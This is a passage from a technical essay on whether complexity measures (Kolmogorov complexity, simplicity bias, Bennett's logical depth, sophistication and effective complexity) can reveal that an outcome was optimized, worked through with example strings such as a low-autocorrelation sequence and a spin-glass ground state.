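Altair has suggested that Kolmogorov complexity covers all computable objectives at once, so optimizing for any of them would lower K(x). This is right for a fixed objective and ever larger systems, because b can grow while K(f|n) stays roughly the same. It can fail for a single system, and E is an example, since anyone with its finite table can compute its energy. The starting state also matters, because if all 1,000 magnets start pointing up, a process that finds E raises the complexity from almost nothing to about 1,000 bits.

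He also gives a reason to expect short objectives. An optimizer that stores its goal is part of the system it optimizes, so the goal must be much smaller than a full description of the system. But the bound depends on how long the goal is relative to b, not relative to the size of the system. A system of a million bits could store a goal of 10,000 bits, one percent of its size, and achieve b = 5,000 bits of optimization. The bound would not guarantee any compressibility in the optimized part.

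A short stored goal can also refer to something outside the optimizer. "Copy that page" is a brief instruction, but if the page is full of random letters, a rule that ranks possible copies has to include every letter. A perfect copy is then as incompressible as the original.

Altair's idea works better if the observer examines the goal and the outcome together. Describing the goal and then giving the outcome's rank takes K(f|n) + n − b + O(log n) bits. That is about b bits less than describing the goal and listing the outcome bit by bit, however long the goal is. For E, the saving is about 1,000 bits in a description of more than 500,000. The observer has to find the goal and be able to read it. If the goal is "copy that page", this includes finding the page.

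The laws of motion are reversible at the finest level, so the complete later state of an isolated system determines the earlier one. The system's shortest description therefore can't shrink by much more than the bits needed to state the laws and the elapsed time. In *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C lists three ways for an agent to simplify one part of the world within this limit. It can release the complexity into the surroundings as heat, store it in its own memory, or use information it already shares with that part.

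The third way doesn't require anywhere to put the removed information. Suppose the agent's memory and the part to be simplified hold the same random string of 1,000 bits. The agent flips each bit of that part where its own copy has a 1, which leaves 1,000 zeros. Before the change, both could be described by one copy of the string and an instruction to repeat it, and afterwards by one copy and an instruction to print zeros. The total therefore stays at about 1,000 bits, although an observer who sees only the simplified part finds that its complexity has dropped sharply.

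### Simple outcomes without selection

Nature can also produce simple outcomes without ranking anything. By the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved, a universal machine given random bits as its program outputs x with probability 2^-K(x), up to a constant factor. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) explains this with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey with M keys types a given 1,000-character text with probability 1/M^1000. If a computer runs what the monkey types, a 21-character instruction is enough to print "01" 500 times, and the monkey types that instruction with probability 1/M^21.

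Most natural processes are not universal machines, but in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived a weaker version for any fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs. A program can run the rule on every possible input, count how often each output appears and give the frequent ones short codes. An output of probability P(x) then has a description of about −log2 P(x) bits, given the rule. If the rule is simple, frequent outputs must be simple too. In practice, they replace K(x) with an estimate from a compressor and fit two constants for each system. They call the pattern *simplicity bias*.

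Researchers have found simplicity bias in RNA folding and in models of the body clock, plant growth and financial trading. For RNA chains of 55 bases, fewer than 0.1 percent of the possible folds account for half of all sequences. A rule based on a random 32-by-32 matrix also strongly favored a few outputs, but they were not especially simple. The matrix itself has a long description, and it affects the outputs much as the table of couplings affects E. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, researchers have not yet determined which systems show the bias.

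Johnston and colleagues tested whether natural selection is needed to explain symmetry in living things. They simulated the evolution of flat shapes that assemble from square tiles, and gave all 13,079,255 possible shapes of 16 tiles the same fitness. The 17 most symmetric shapes, about a millionth of the total, made up roughly 30 percent of the outcomes. Selection favored shapes of 16 tiles whether or not they were symmetric, so symmetric shapes were common only because random mutations produced them more often. Protein complexes in a public database show a similar bias toward symmetry. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports that in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, which are simple computer-drawn creatures, a bias in which forms mutations produce can even outweigh selection.

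The largest test so far uses cubes with sticky faces. In *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) drew a billion random sets of rules for which faces stick together. About 17 million of these sets each built one finite structure reliably. More than half of those built only a single cube, and the rest built about 200,000 different structures. The probability of a structure fell roughly exponentially with the information needed to specify its assembly. When a structure needs few rules, the remaining rules can vary freely, so many rule sets produce it. Symmetry only partly predicted how much information a structure needed. A row of four cubes has the same symmetry as a two-by-two square but needs considerably more information, because its parts can't share rules as easily.

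A regular shape in nature may therefore be the best one under a simple physical law, or it may only be easy to generate. Dingle calls these the external and internal explanations of simplicity, and we cannot tell which applies from the shape alone. The choice of null distribution can matter enormously. Suppose an optimum among strings of 1,000 bits has a description of 50 bits. Uniform guessing finds it about once in 2^1000 tries. A process that produces each string with probability about 2^-K(x|n) finds it about once in 2^50, or 10^15, tries without comparing any alternatives. Dingle and Hutter propose such sampling as a search method. If we use this process as the null distribution, −log2 P(x) is about equal to K(x|n), so the randomness deficiency is close to zero for every string and the test has no power.

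A test is still somewhat possible in real systems, because simplicity bias only sets an upper limit on probability, and some simple outputs are rare. Dingle and colleagues found that in short RNA chains, these outputs come from sequences that are simpler than average. Few sequences produce a rare output, so we can describe any of them by naming the output and the sequence's position in the short list of those that produce it. A simple outcome that the system rarely produces has a large deficiency even against the biased null distribution, and is evidence that something other than chance chose the input.

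## Logical depth as evidence of long computation

A compressibility test gives similar results for a two-headed coin, a pulsar and D, although the short programs that produce such outcomes can differ enormously in speed. A program can print 1,000 ones in an instant, but finding D takes a vast search. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed *logical depth* to measure this difference. An object is deep if producing it from a short description takes a long computation.

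### Fast programs and ad hoc assumptions

Every string has a fast program that contains the string and prints it. Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) therefore defines depth with two numbers. A string x is *d-deep with s bits of significance* if every program p that outputs x in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits, meaning that K(p) ≤ |p| − s, where |p| is the length of p.

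Bennett treats each program for x as a possible explanation of how x arose. A compressible program is a poor explanation, because a shorter program could generate it. For example, a program that stores and prints C, the digits of π, is about 1,020 bits long. If a 400-bit program can calculate those digits, about 620 bits of the printing program are redundant. Anyone who thinks the digits have no common cause must accept 620 bits of coincidence that the calculation would explain. Bennett calls such bits ad hoc assumptions. Under the 2^-L prior, the printing program has 2^-620 times the weight of the program that calculates π.

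In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett gives a second version that resembles an ordinary statistical test. The universal machine reads coin tosses in place of a program, and only the runs that output x count. The string x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if the runs that finish within t steps make up less than 2^-b of the total probability of those that count. The two versions could disagree about a string that has many long, fast programs but no short, fast one, though nobody has proved that such strings exist.

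To give a string x a single depth value, we can fix the significance at b bits. The depth is then the shortest time in which a b-incompressible program outputs x (Antunes et al., 2017). Delahaye and Vidal (2016) stress in *Organized Complexity* that this is the time needed to get from the description to the string, so decompression time can serve as a rough estimate. Depth doesn't include the effort of finding the description.

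### The slow-growth law

A flask of sterile nutrient could turn into a flask of bacteria without violating the second law of thermodynamics, because the change would lower the free energy. But this never happens unless a bacterium gets in. Bennett attributes this to a *slow-growth law*: a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

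The proof for deterministic processes follows from the definition. Suppose that a process describable in g bits turns x into y in t steps. Suppose also that x is shallow, meaning that some program p outputs x in fewer than d steps and is compressible by less than s bits.

1. Put the description of the process in front of p. The combined program q outputs y in fewer than about d + t steps.
2. The length of q is |p| + g.
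3. Anyone with a short description of q can recover p by removing the description of the process. If the instruction to do so takes c bits, then K(p) ≤ K(q) + c.
4. By assumption K(p) > |p| − s, so K(q) > |q| − (s + g + c).

So q is a fast program for y and is compressible by less than s + g + c bits, which means y is not (d + t)-deep at that significance. For example, suppose y is 10^12-deep with 500 bits of significance, the process took a million steps, and g and c add up to 150 bits. Then x was already almost 10^12-deep, with at least 350 bits of significance.

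If the process also uses random bits, q has to contain them. Fewer than one in 2^k random strings can be compressed by more than k bits, even given p. The probability that the process adds k bits of significance is therefore at most about 2^-k.

This bound is used in the same way as the one for randomness deficiency. But while a large deficiency is evidence against a particular null distribution, great depth is evidence against every process that is fast, has a short description and starts from shallow material. Such processes include the two-headed coin and the cooling lodestone, whose outcomes both trigger the compressibility test.

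### Depth of the test strings

A is shallow because the program that prints it is fast and has almost no redundancy. B is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. C is only slightly deeper, since a simple method calculates n binary digits of π in roughly n^2 steps, or about a million here. Bennett suggests that the second million digits might be deep, but this is unproven, and an ordinary computer can calculate them in seconds. E resembles A because an observer without the couplings cannot compress it. The program that prints E is therefore a good explanation of it, however hard the search for E was.

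D is the only one of the five that could be very deep. We again assume that 400 bits are enough to state the low-autocorrelation rule and a search method. At N = 1,000, the best exact search takes roughly 2^800 steps. A program can save time by storing part of the answer and searching for the rest. If each stored bit halves the remaining search, the options are as follows.

| Bits of D stored | Program length in bits | Steps | Compressible by |
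|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 2^800 | 0 |
| 100 | 500 | 2^700 | 100 |
| 300 | 700 | 2^500 | 300 |
| 600 | 1,000 | 2^200 | 600 |
| All 1,000 | 1,020 | About 1,000 | 620 |

On these figures, D is 2^200-deep with 600 bits of significance, because any faster program must contain more than 600 bits of the answer. A computer running at 10^18 steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 2^118 steps.

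### How long the search for D takes

Exact methods have improved slowly. Trying every string of length N takes time proportional to N × 2^N. Branch-and-bound methods are faster. They fix the bits at both ends of the string and work inward. At each stage they calculate a lower limit on the energy of all possible completions, and discard those completions if the limit is above the best energy already known. According to Packebusch and Mertens, the original version took about 1.85^N steps, later versions reduced the base to 1.80 and 1.79, and Packebusch and Mertens' own version reduced it to 1.73. The largest solved length rose from 60 to 64 and then to 66.

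With their method, a laptop can solve N = 43 in under an hour, but N = 66 would take a single processor about 35 years. By the same formula, N = 100 would take more than six billion processor-years.

The figure of 2^800 is nevertheless only an upper limit on the depth of D, because an exact search also proves that no better string exists, which a program for D doesn't need to do. Packebusch and Mertens used the lowest energy that heuristic searches had found as the value to beat, and in every case their exact search confirmed that it was the minimum. A program for D could store the minimum energy in about 17 bits and run a heuristic until it reached that value.

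Nobody knows how long it would take to find the optimal low-autocorrelation binary sequence (LABS) of 1,000 bits. *New Improvements in Solving Large LABS Instances Using Massively Parallelizable Memetic Tabu Search* (2025) reports better sequences than any previously known for 12 lengths between 92 and 118 bits, so earlier heuristics had missed the optimum even at these shorter lengths. Beyond about 200 bits, the best known sequences are noticeably worse, and Packebusch and Mertens say researchers generally attribute this to failing heuristics.

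Hidden structure in D could also reduce the significance. Some strings of odd length are skew-symmetric, meaning that one half determines the other. Packebusch and Mertens list 31 odd lengths up to 65, and 21 of them have a skew-symmetric optimum. A string of even length can't be skew-symmetric, but the best string of 28 bits is a skew-symmetric string of 27 bits with one bit added. If D had a similar structure, a fast program would need only about 500 of its bits.

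### The assumption that no shortcut exists

Calling D deep therefore assumes that no short program prints it quickly. The usual evidence for such an assumption is a proof that the problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but the question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

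*On the Support Geometry and Complexity of LABS* (Cruz-Santos, 2026) shows that this kind of evidence is probably unavailable for D, because the low-autocorrelation problem has so few instances. An instance is the question of whether some string of length N has an energy of at most B, and the number of instances that take up to l symbols to write grows no faster than l^4. By Mahaney's theorem, a problem with so few instances can't be NP-hard in the usual sense unless P = NP. This doesn't make D easy to find, but it leaves the failure of past attempts as the main evidence that D is hard to find.

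In October 2026 a much better supported assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proved false. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed it in 1999, and many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis states that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes about 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, apart from constants and smaller factors, so the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm without human input.

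This has not made D any easier to find. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems that need many extra variables when translated into 3-SAT. A direct translation of D's energy rule would need a variable for each of 499,500 products, while the original problem has only 1,000 bits. The algorithm also has no advantage at practical sizes. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that even the faster version in OpenAI's paper remains an exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the same blog as his earlier post, Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the solvers people already use.

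Depth is a property of a single string of fixed length, so an algorithm that is faster only for extremely long inputs doesn't change it. But the hypothesis had stood for 27 years and a whole field had been built on it, while the assumption about D has been scrutinized far less.

Bennett constructs deep strings without relying on any unproven assumption. The procedure simulates every program for up to 2^N steps and prints the first N-bit string that random programs produce in that time with a total probability below 2^(−N/2). Such a string exists because the probabilities add up to at most 1, so the 2^N strings of that length cannot all reach 2^(−N/2). The procedure is a short program for the string, so the string is 2^N-deep with nearly N/2 bits of confidence. Running the procedure takes a number of steps doubly exponential in N, so no physical process could do it.

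### Depth and optimization

An outcome can be deep even though nothing was optimizing. Bennett's example is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that all follow one rule, which doesn't rank the patterns they form. A cell's next color is the opposite of its previous one if exactly two of its four nearest neighbors, two on either side, are black. Otherwise it is the same. Bennett starts the row in a repeating pattern with one defect, and a wake of increasingly intricate structure spreads from the defect. In his account, the depth rises steadily at first because the quickest plausible way to produce the pattern is to run the rule for as long as it actually ran.

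The claim that no shortcut exists is again an assumption. Proving that an automaton reaches a depth far greater than its size would require settling whether every long computation that fits in a small memory has a fast equivalent. This problem, known as P versus PSPACE, is unsolved.

Much later the automaton becomes shallow again. Its rule is reversible, so in principle the exact state still determines the whole past. But after a run comparable to the time the system takes to return to its starting state, the pattern looks random. A program that just prints the pattern then has almost no redundancy, so it explains the pattern about as well as the true history does.

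Conversely, a strongly optimized outcome can be shallow. B is one example, and so is a crystal in its lowest-energy state, which is equally easy to describe and quick to generate. A less obvious example is the string produced by the explicit construction for low-autocorrelation strings. Its energy is less than a sixth of the average for random strings. People needed considerable ingenuity to discover the construction, but a short program can write the string out almost at once. E is also shallow, but because it has no short program.

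Logical depth detects optimization only when the optimization required a long search and the outcome has a short description. Any other long computation with a compressible result can also produce high depth.

### Depth relative to other data

E may be deep to an observer who has the couplings. Bennett calls an object y *deep relative to* x if every near-shortest program that computes y from x is slow. Given the couplings, about 100 bits of instructions can specify E through an exhaustive search, while a fast program apparently has to contain most of E's 1,000 bits. E's depth relative to its couplings would then have up to 900 bits of significance. This also assumes that there is no shortcut. A fast method that worked for every table of couplings would prove that P = NP, but randomly drawn tables could be easier than the worst ones.

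Relative depth measures how much computation it takes to get from one object to another, which shared information does not. Bennett rejected shared information as a measure of organization because trivial processes create a great deal of it. If you smash a piece of glass, the matching surfaces of the fragments share information about the position of every atom along the break. The link between E and its couplings is different because recovering E from the couplings takes a long computation.

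Even so, one object can be deep relative to another without any long computation having taken place. For example, a computer can quickly pick two large primes at random and multiply them. If there is no fast way to factor the product, the primes are deep relative to it. Relative depth is therefore evidence of a long computation only if the other object came first. When the order is unknown, it is safer to ask whether the objects are deep when taken together. The primes and their product are not, because a fast program can store the primes and multiply them.

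Two shallow objects can also form a deep pair. Let r be a record of 1,000 coin tosses, and let y be D with each bit flipped wherever r has a 1. Each string is as random as A, so an observer with only one of them sees noise. Someone with both can recover D in 1,000 steps, so by the slow-growth law the pair must be about as deep as D.

### Copies, padding and noise

In Bennett's flask, going from no bacteria to one increases depth greatly, while going from one to billions increases it only slightly. The same is true of strings. Copying D a thousand times is a fast process with a short description, and so is cutting one copy out of the result. The slow-growth law, applied in both directions, therefore shows that the million-bit string and D have almost the same depth, although the randomness deficiency against fair coin tosses would rise from about 600 bits to nearly a million. Padding D with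 zeros or random digits also leaves its depth almost unchanged.

Noise mainly reduces the significance. If ten randomly chosen bits of D are flipped, a short program for the damaged string has to include their positions, which takes about 78 bits. The printing program for that string is then compressible by roughly 540 bits instead of 620. With enough flips, the string would be indistinguishable from A.

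### Plausible and actual histories

Depth describes an object's most plausible history, which is often shorter than its actual history. A computer might run for a year and then print 1,000 zeros, but Delahaye and Vidal point out that the zeros are still shallow, because another short program prints them at once. Bennett gives the physical example of an old rock. Its isotopes show that it solidified long ago, but the rock is not deep, because a simulation could reproduce its aging quickly.

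*Thermodynamic depth*, which Lloyd and Pagels proposed in 1988, measures the entropy that a system produced during its actual evolution. The rock's history is deep by that measure. But calculating thermodynamic depth requires knowing the history, so an observer who has only the outcome can't use it.

The actual history can also be shorter than the plausible one. A thousand tosses of a fair coin could produce D, and an observer who inferred a long computation would be wrong. The string's depth and optimization power would be the same as if a computer had searched for it, because both depend only on the outcome. The slow-growth law limits how often such mistakes occur, since a fast random process reaches s bits of significance with probability at most about 2^-s.

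Smaller strokes of luck are more likely. A random search that needs 2^50 steps on average will succeed within 2^30 steps about once in a million runs. In those runs, an observer who inferred 2^50 steps of work from the result would overestimate by a factor of at least a million.

Delahaye and Vidal imagine a walker who finds a million binary digits of π carved into a tree trunk. The walker can dismiss chance and conclude that the digits came from a short program, most likely run by someone who then carved the result as a hoax. The carver could also have copied the digits from a book. A carving of D would be just as deep whether the carver had done the search or copied the answer. Depth indicates that a long computation probably took place somewhere in an object's history, but whoever delivered the object need not have done it.

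## Sophistication and effective complexity

Logical depth measures how long it takes to generate an outcome. *Sophistication* and *effective complexity* are two attempts to measure how much of an outcome's description is pattern rather than noise. Much of a genome's description seems to be pattern, for example, while the description of a record of coin tosses is all noise. The hope was that both measures would be low for A, the fair tosses, and B, the run of ones, and high for things like organisms and engines.

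### Two-part descriptions

Suppose a string of 1,000 bits contains 100 ones, scattered without any further pattern. We can describe it in two parts. The first gives the pattern, which is that 100 of the bits are ones. If we already know the length, this takes about 10 bits, because the number of ones could be anything from 0 to 1,000. The second identifies the string among all those with exactly 100 ones. There are about 2^464 of these, so the string's position in an ordered list of them takes about 464 bits. The total is about 474 bits, less than half the length of the string.

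The set of strings that fit the pattern is a *model*. Any finite set S that contains x can serve as a model, and the two-part description then has a length of

K(S) + log2 |S|,

where |S| is the number of strings in S and K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists them all and halts. Here are four models of the example string, leaving out the fixed instructions.

| Model | Bits to state the model | Bits to pick out the string | Total |
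|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strings with 100 ones | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| Those whose list position starts with the same 100 bits | 110 | 364 | 474 |
| The string alone | 474 | 0 | 474 |

The division between pattern and noise is not obvious in general. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, give the example of a painting, in which the relevant information could be the image, the brush strokes or even finer detail. They credit Kolmogorov with a rule for making the division, which he presented at a 1973 conference in Tallinn. The rule is to choose the simplest model whose two-part description is about as short as the shortest description of any kind. In the table, the last three models tie at 474 bits, and the simplest of them states only the number of ones. Ordinary statistics gives the same answer, because the number of heads in a series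 of tosses contains all the information the series has about the coin's bias.

Kolmogorov also defined a *structure function*, which shows how well models of limited complexity can do:

h(i) = the smallest log2 |S| among models S of x with K(S) ≤ i.

For the example string, h starts at 1,000 and drops to 464 by the time i reaches 10. After that it falls by only one bit for each bit added to the model. This slower rate is always possible, because we can cut any model's list in half and use one more bit to specify which half contains x. The steep part of the curve therefore contains the pattern, and the later bits only move noise from the second part of the description to the first.

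### Three definitions of nearly the same quantity

The *sophistication* of x with slack c is the smallest K(S) among models of x for which

K(S) + log2 |S| ≤ K(x) + c.

The slack is needed because even the best two-part description may be a few bits longer than the shortest program. The example string has a sophistication of about 10 bits, but with a slack of 526 bits, the set of all 1,000-bit strings would also qualify, and the sophistication would drop to zero.

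The term "sophistication" comes from Moshe Koppel, whose models were functions instead of sets. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) uses a simplified version, in which the model is a program p that turns some input d into x, and the sophistication of x is the length of p. The program must halt on every input. Otherwise, p could be a short interpreter and d the shortest program for x, so every string would have sophistication close to zero. The condition that a program listing a set must eventually finish serves the same purpose.

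Effective complexity comes from the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd. In Gell-Mann's *ISIS Opening Address* (2005), it is roughly the length of a very precise description of an entity's regularities, leaving out the features treated as random or incidental. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, turned this into an exact definition. Their models are probability distributions. A distribution E has an entropy H(E), which is the average number of bits needed to pick out one of its outcomes. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among distributions that meet two conditions:

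E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1 + δ))

K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ.

The first condition requires that x not be much less probable than a typical outcome of E. The second limits the total length of the description, and δ and Δ set how much slack the conditions allow. Ay and colleagues compare E to a scientific theory inferred from a single set of data. The theory should be simple but also leave little to chance.

For the example string, E could be a coin that lands on 1 a tenth of the time. It gives every string with 100 ones a probability of 2^-469, and its entropy over 1,000 tosses is also 469 bits, so the string meets the first condition even with δ = 0. Picking out the string takes about 5 bits more with the coin than with the set of strings with exactly 100 ones, because the coin also allows other numbers of ones.

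Ay and colleagues proved that effective complexity nearly equals the complexity of Kolmogorov's simplest adequate model. According to Antunes and colleagues, the versions that use sets, functions or distributions as models all agree to within a multiple of log n for strings of length n, provided the slack can also differ by that much. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, adds that one can look for the shortest two-part description, the smallest set, or the set in which x has the lowest randomness deficiency, and reach essentially the same measure. We can therefore call all of these measures sophistication.

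However, Antunes and colleagues proved that for some strings, increasing the slack from c to c plus a multiple of log c reduces the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a curve rather than a single number. A common repair, *coarse sophistication*, minimizes the sum of c and the sophistication at slack c, which penalizes extra slack.

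### Which strings have high sophistication

Incompressible strings have low sophistication, as intended. Ay and colleagues proved an upper limit of log n plus smaller terms. The limit holds because the set of all n-bit strings is an adequate model, and we only need to state n to specify it. For A, the limit is between 10 and 20 bits. Nearly all strings are incompressible, so nearly all have low sophistication.

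Kolmogorov asked whether any strings have high sophistication, and Alexander Shen proved that they exist. We can construct one of 1,000 bits as follows.

1. Take every set that a program of fewer than 450 bits can list, and keep the sets with at most 2^550 members.
2. There are fewer than 2^450 such programs, so these sets together contain fewer than 2^1000 strings. At least one 1,000-bit string belongs to none of them. Let x be the first such string in numerical order.
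3. To compute x, we need to know which of the programs halt. Their number is enough, because we can run all the programs until that many have halted. Stating this number takes about 450 bits, so K(x) is at most about 450 bits plus a small allowance.
4. Any model of x with a complexity below 450 bits has more than 2^550 members, so its two-part description is longer than 550 bits. That is too long unless the slack is close to 100 bits.

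The sophistication of x is therefore at least 450 bits at any smaller slack. Ay and colleagues used a stronger version of this argument, from Gács and colleagues, to show that for every length n, some strings have effective complexity close to n.

Nobody could carry out the third step in practice, because it requires waiting for the slowest halting program, and some programs of 450 bits run for far longer than anyone could wait before they halt. The *Busy Beaver function* BB(k) is the longest time that any halting program of at most k bits can run. It eventually exceeds every function that a program can compute. If a program could compute an upper limit on BB(k) for every k, we could decide whether any program halts by running it for that long, but Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this.

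### The link to logical depth

Sophistication is a length and logical depth is a time, but the Busy Beaver function allows them to be compared. Antunes and colleagues convert a running time of t steps into the length of the shortest program that runs for at least t steps and then halts. After this conversion, depth and sophistication differ by at most a multiple of log n, with a similar allowance for slack.

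The conversion makes ordinary running times very small. D may be 2^200-deep, but a short program can count to 2^200, so D's converted depth is only the few bits needed to specify 200 plus a fixed number of bits for the counting instructions. Similarly, Bennett's constructed strings are 2^N-deep but have a sophistication of only about log N. The string from Shen's argument has a converted depth of about 450 bits, so its actual depth is comparable to BB(450).

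Ay and colleagues found a threshold above which depth must be enormous. It involves the *plain complexity* C(x), the length of the shortest program for x when the machine doesn't need the program itself to show where it ends. K(C(x)) is the length of the shortest description of that number, which is at most about log n. Let f be any increasing function that a program can compute. If the effective complexity of x exceeds

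K(C(x)) + K(f) + K(z) + a constant,

then every program for x that is within z bits of the shortest takes more than f(C(x)) steps. The function f can have a short description and still grow absurdly fast. In their example, f(n) is a tower of n's, each the exponent of the one below, to a height of n.

The theorem requires enough slack and applies to strings for which K(x) is close to C(x) + K(C(x)), which is true of most strings. Ay and colleagues compare the threshold to a phase transition, such as water freezing. Depth is astronomical above the threshold, but below it can be as small as the time needed to print the string. Incompressible strings lie just below the threshold.

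### Why feasible processes produce low sophistication

The proof of the threshold theorem also shows why sophistication cannot detect optimization. Suppose a program of L bits is nearly the shortest that outputs a 1,000-bit outcome x, and it halts within T steps. We can then build a very simple model of x.

1. Run every program of up to L bits for T steps, and list the outputs of those that halt.
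2. The list is certain to end, so it is a valid model. It has fewer than 2^(L + 1) members, and x is one of them.
3. Stating the model requires L, T and some fixed instructions. L is at most about 1,020, which takes 10 bits. We can round T up to a number with a short description, such as 2^1000, for about 10 more.
4. Picking x out of the list takes at most L + 1 bits.

The two-part description is therefore only about 20 bits longer than L, apart from the fixed instructions. If the slack covers this difference, the sophistication of x is at most about 20 bits plus the length of those instructions. The limit of 2^1000 steps is large enough for every feasible computation and even for the infeasible search for D.

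None of these steps depends on what the program does. The limit would be the same whether it printed ones, calculated π or compared all 2^1000 strings under some objective. By the slow-growth law, a feasible process that starts from shallow material almost always produces an outcome with a fast, nearly incompressible program, allowing for the length of the process's own description. All six test strings therefore have low sophistication, including E and F, although one resulted from optimization and the other from encryption.

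The fixed instructions have to simulate other programs, which could take several hundred bits on some machines. A 1,000-bit string would then be too short for the result to be visible. But the instructions stay the same length as the strings grow, so they hardly matter for a string of a billion bits.

The result is surprising for highly structured objects such as an English text, whose model we might expect to contain a dictionary and a grammar. The simple model above is much shorter and leaves the dictionary and grammar to the second part of the description, where they help to pick out the text. Almost all the structure therefore ends up in the part that was meant for noise, although two-part descriptions were supposed to separate the two.

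The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noticed the problem when he tried to use sophistication to answer a question from the physicist Sean Carroll. Carroll had asked why complexity seems to rise and then fall, as when milk poured into coffee forms intricate tendrils before the two mix completely. *The First Law of Complexodynamics* first considers a deterministic system that starts in a simple state. Its state after t steps can be described by the starting state, the rule of motion and the number t. Only the description of t grows, and it takes about log2 t bits, which is 60 bits after 10^18 steps, however elaborate the tendrils look. The sophistication can't be larger than this plus a constant, because the state alone is always a valid model.

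If the system also involves chance, its state can contain any number of random bits, so K(x) can grow quickly. But the same information describes the set of all states the system could have reached by time t. When those states are equally likely, the actual state is almost always a typical member of the set, so the sophistication again stays below about log2 t plus a constant.

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, extend the argument to outcomes with unequal probabilities. They group the possible outputs of a short random program by probability, so that the outputs in each group are about equally likely. For example, one group could contain the outputs with probabilities between 2^-301 and 2^-300. Specifying a group takes the program and about log2 n bits for the group's number. Few outputs in a group can be described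 in far fewer bits than it takes to give their position in the group, so the actual output is almost certainly typical of its group. They conclude that sophistication never becomes large for a coffee cup or other physical systems.

In *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations*, Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2010) showed that long typical outputs of a stationary process have low effective complexity under fairly weak conditions. A stationary process is one whose statistical properties stay the same over time, and it does not have to be computable for the result to hold.

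Antunes and colleagues report that the simplest adequate model of a string x can hold a lot of information about which programs halt, so it is hard to regard the model as x with its noise removed. One proposed change to the definition is to accept a model only if a short program that halts on every input can compute it from x. Some strings have a much higher sophistication under this rule. But a model that takes only about 20 bits to state always passes, because a short program can produce it without using x, so the limit for feasible outcomes remains.

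High sophistication would be strong evidence against every feasible process that starts from shallow material, including every optimizer. We should expect low sophistication with or without an optimizer. As a remedy, Aaronson proposes limiting the computing time allowed for models. Another remedy is to require models to reproduce features that an observer considers important.

### Requiring models to reproduce chosen features

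Gell-Mann and Lloyd allowed for such requirements. In the version by Ay and colleagues, the observer restricts which distributions can serve as models. They imagine a scientist looking for theories that explain the state of the universe, including the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. If the scientist considers this value important, they will accept only theories that predict a value near it. Another scientist may regard the value as an accident and accept simpler theories. The first will tend to find a higher effective complexity for the same universe, and never a lower one, because a restriction only removes models.

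The philosopher James McAllister objects to this dependence on the observer. In *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content* (2003), he argues that a string has no unique effective complexity. If the string is a set of measurements, the value depends on the investigators' interests. If it is only a string, the value is close to zero, equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on how we separate the regular part from the rest. He concludes that effective complexity is not a suitable measure of information content.

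Gell-Mann had already accepted part of McAllister's criticism. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he noted in a 1994 lecture that simplicity and complexity depend on who is describing a thing and at what level of detail. One can reply that the value becomes definite once we state the context, and is then informative about both the object and the context. The choice of context need not be a matter of taste. In an example from Ay and colleagues, an experimenter studying a gas in a laboratory already knows its temperature or total energy, and an acceptable model has to agree with that known value.

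Without such requirements, the definition leaves less to the observer than McAllister suggests. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* presents this as the attraction of sophistication. The definition selects a set for each string, so nobody has to decide which details of an image to blur. Once we fix the machine and the slack, the value is unique. But it is close to zero for any outcome of a feasible process, which is the first of McAllister's three possibilities. An observer who wants a larger value has to supply the features, and the charge of subjectivity then applies.

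### When the chosen feature is a goal

The natural feature to require in a test of optimization is success at a goal. Suppose we accept only models whose members all do at least as well as x under an objective f. This is stricter than requiring a good average, but it makes the consequences easy to calculate.

If x has an optimization power of b bits, only 2^(n − b) strings do at least as well, so no acceptable model S can have more members than that. But S and the position of x within it still have to describe x completely, which requires K(S) + log2 |S| to be at least K(x), apart from a constant. Therefore

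K(S) ≥ K(x) − (n − b) = b − d(x),

where d(x) is the randomness deficiency against fair tosses, n − K(x), with the length n supplied. With the goal as a requirement, the sophistication of x is at least its optimization power minus its randomness deficiency. The table uses the same assumed program lengths as before.

| Outcome | Goal | Optimization power | Randomness deficiency | Sophistication with the goal required |
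|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fair tosses | Be exactly A | 1,000 | 0 | About 1,000 |
| B, all ones | Many ones | 1,000 | 900 | About 100 |
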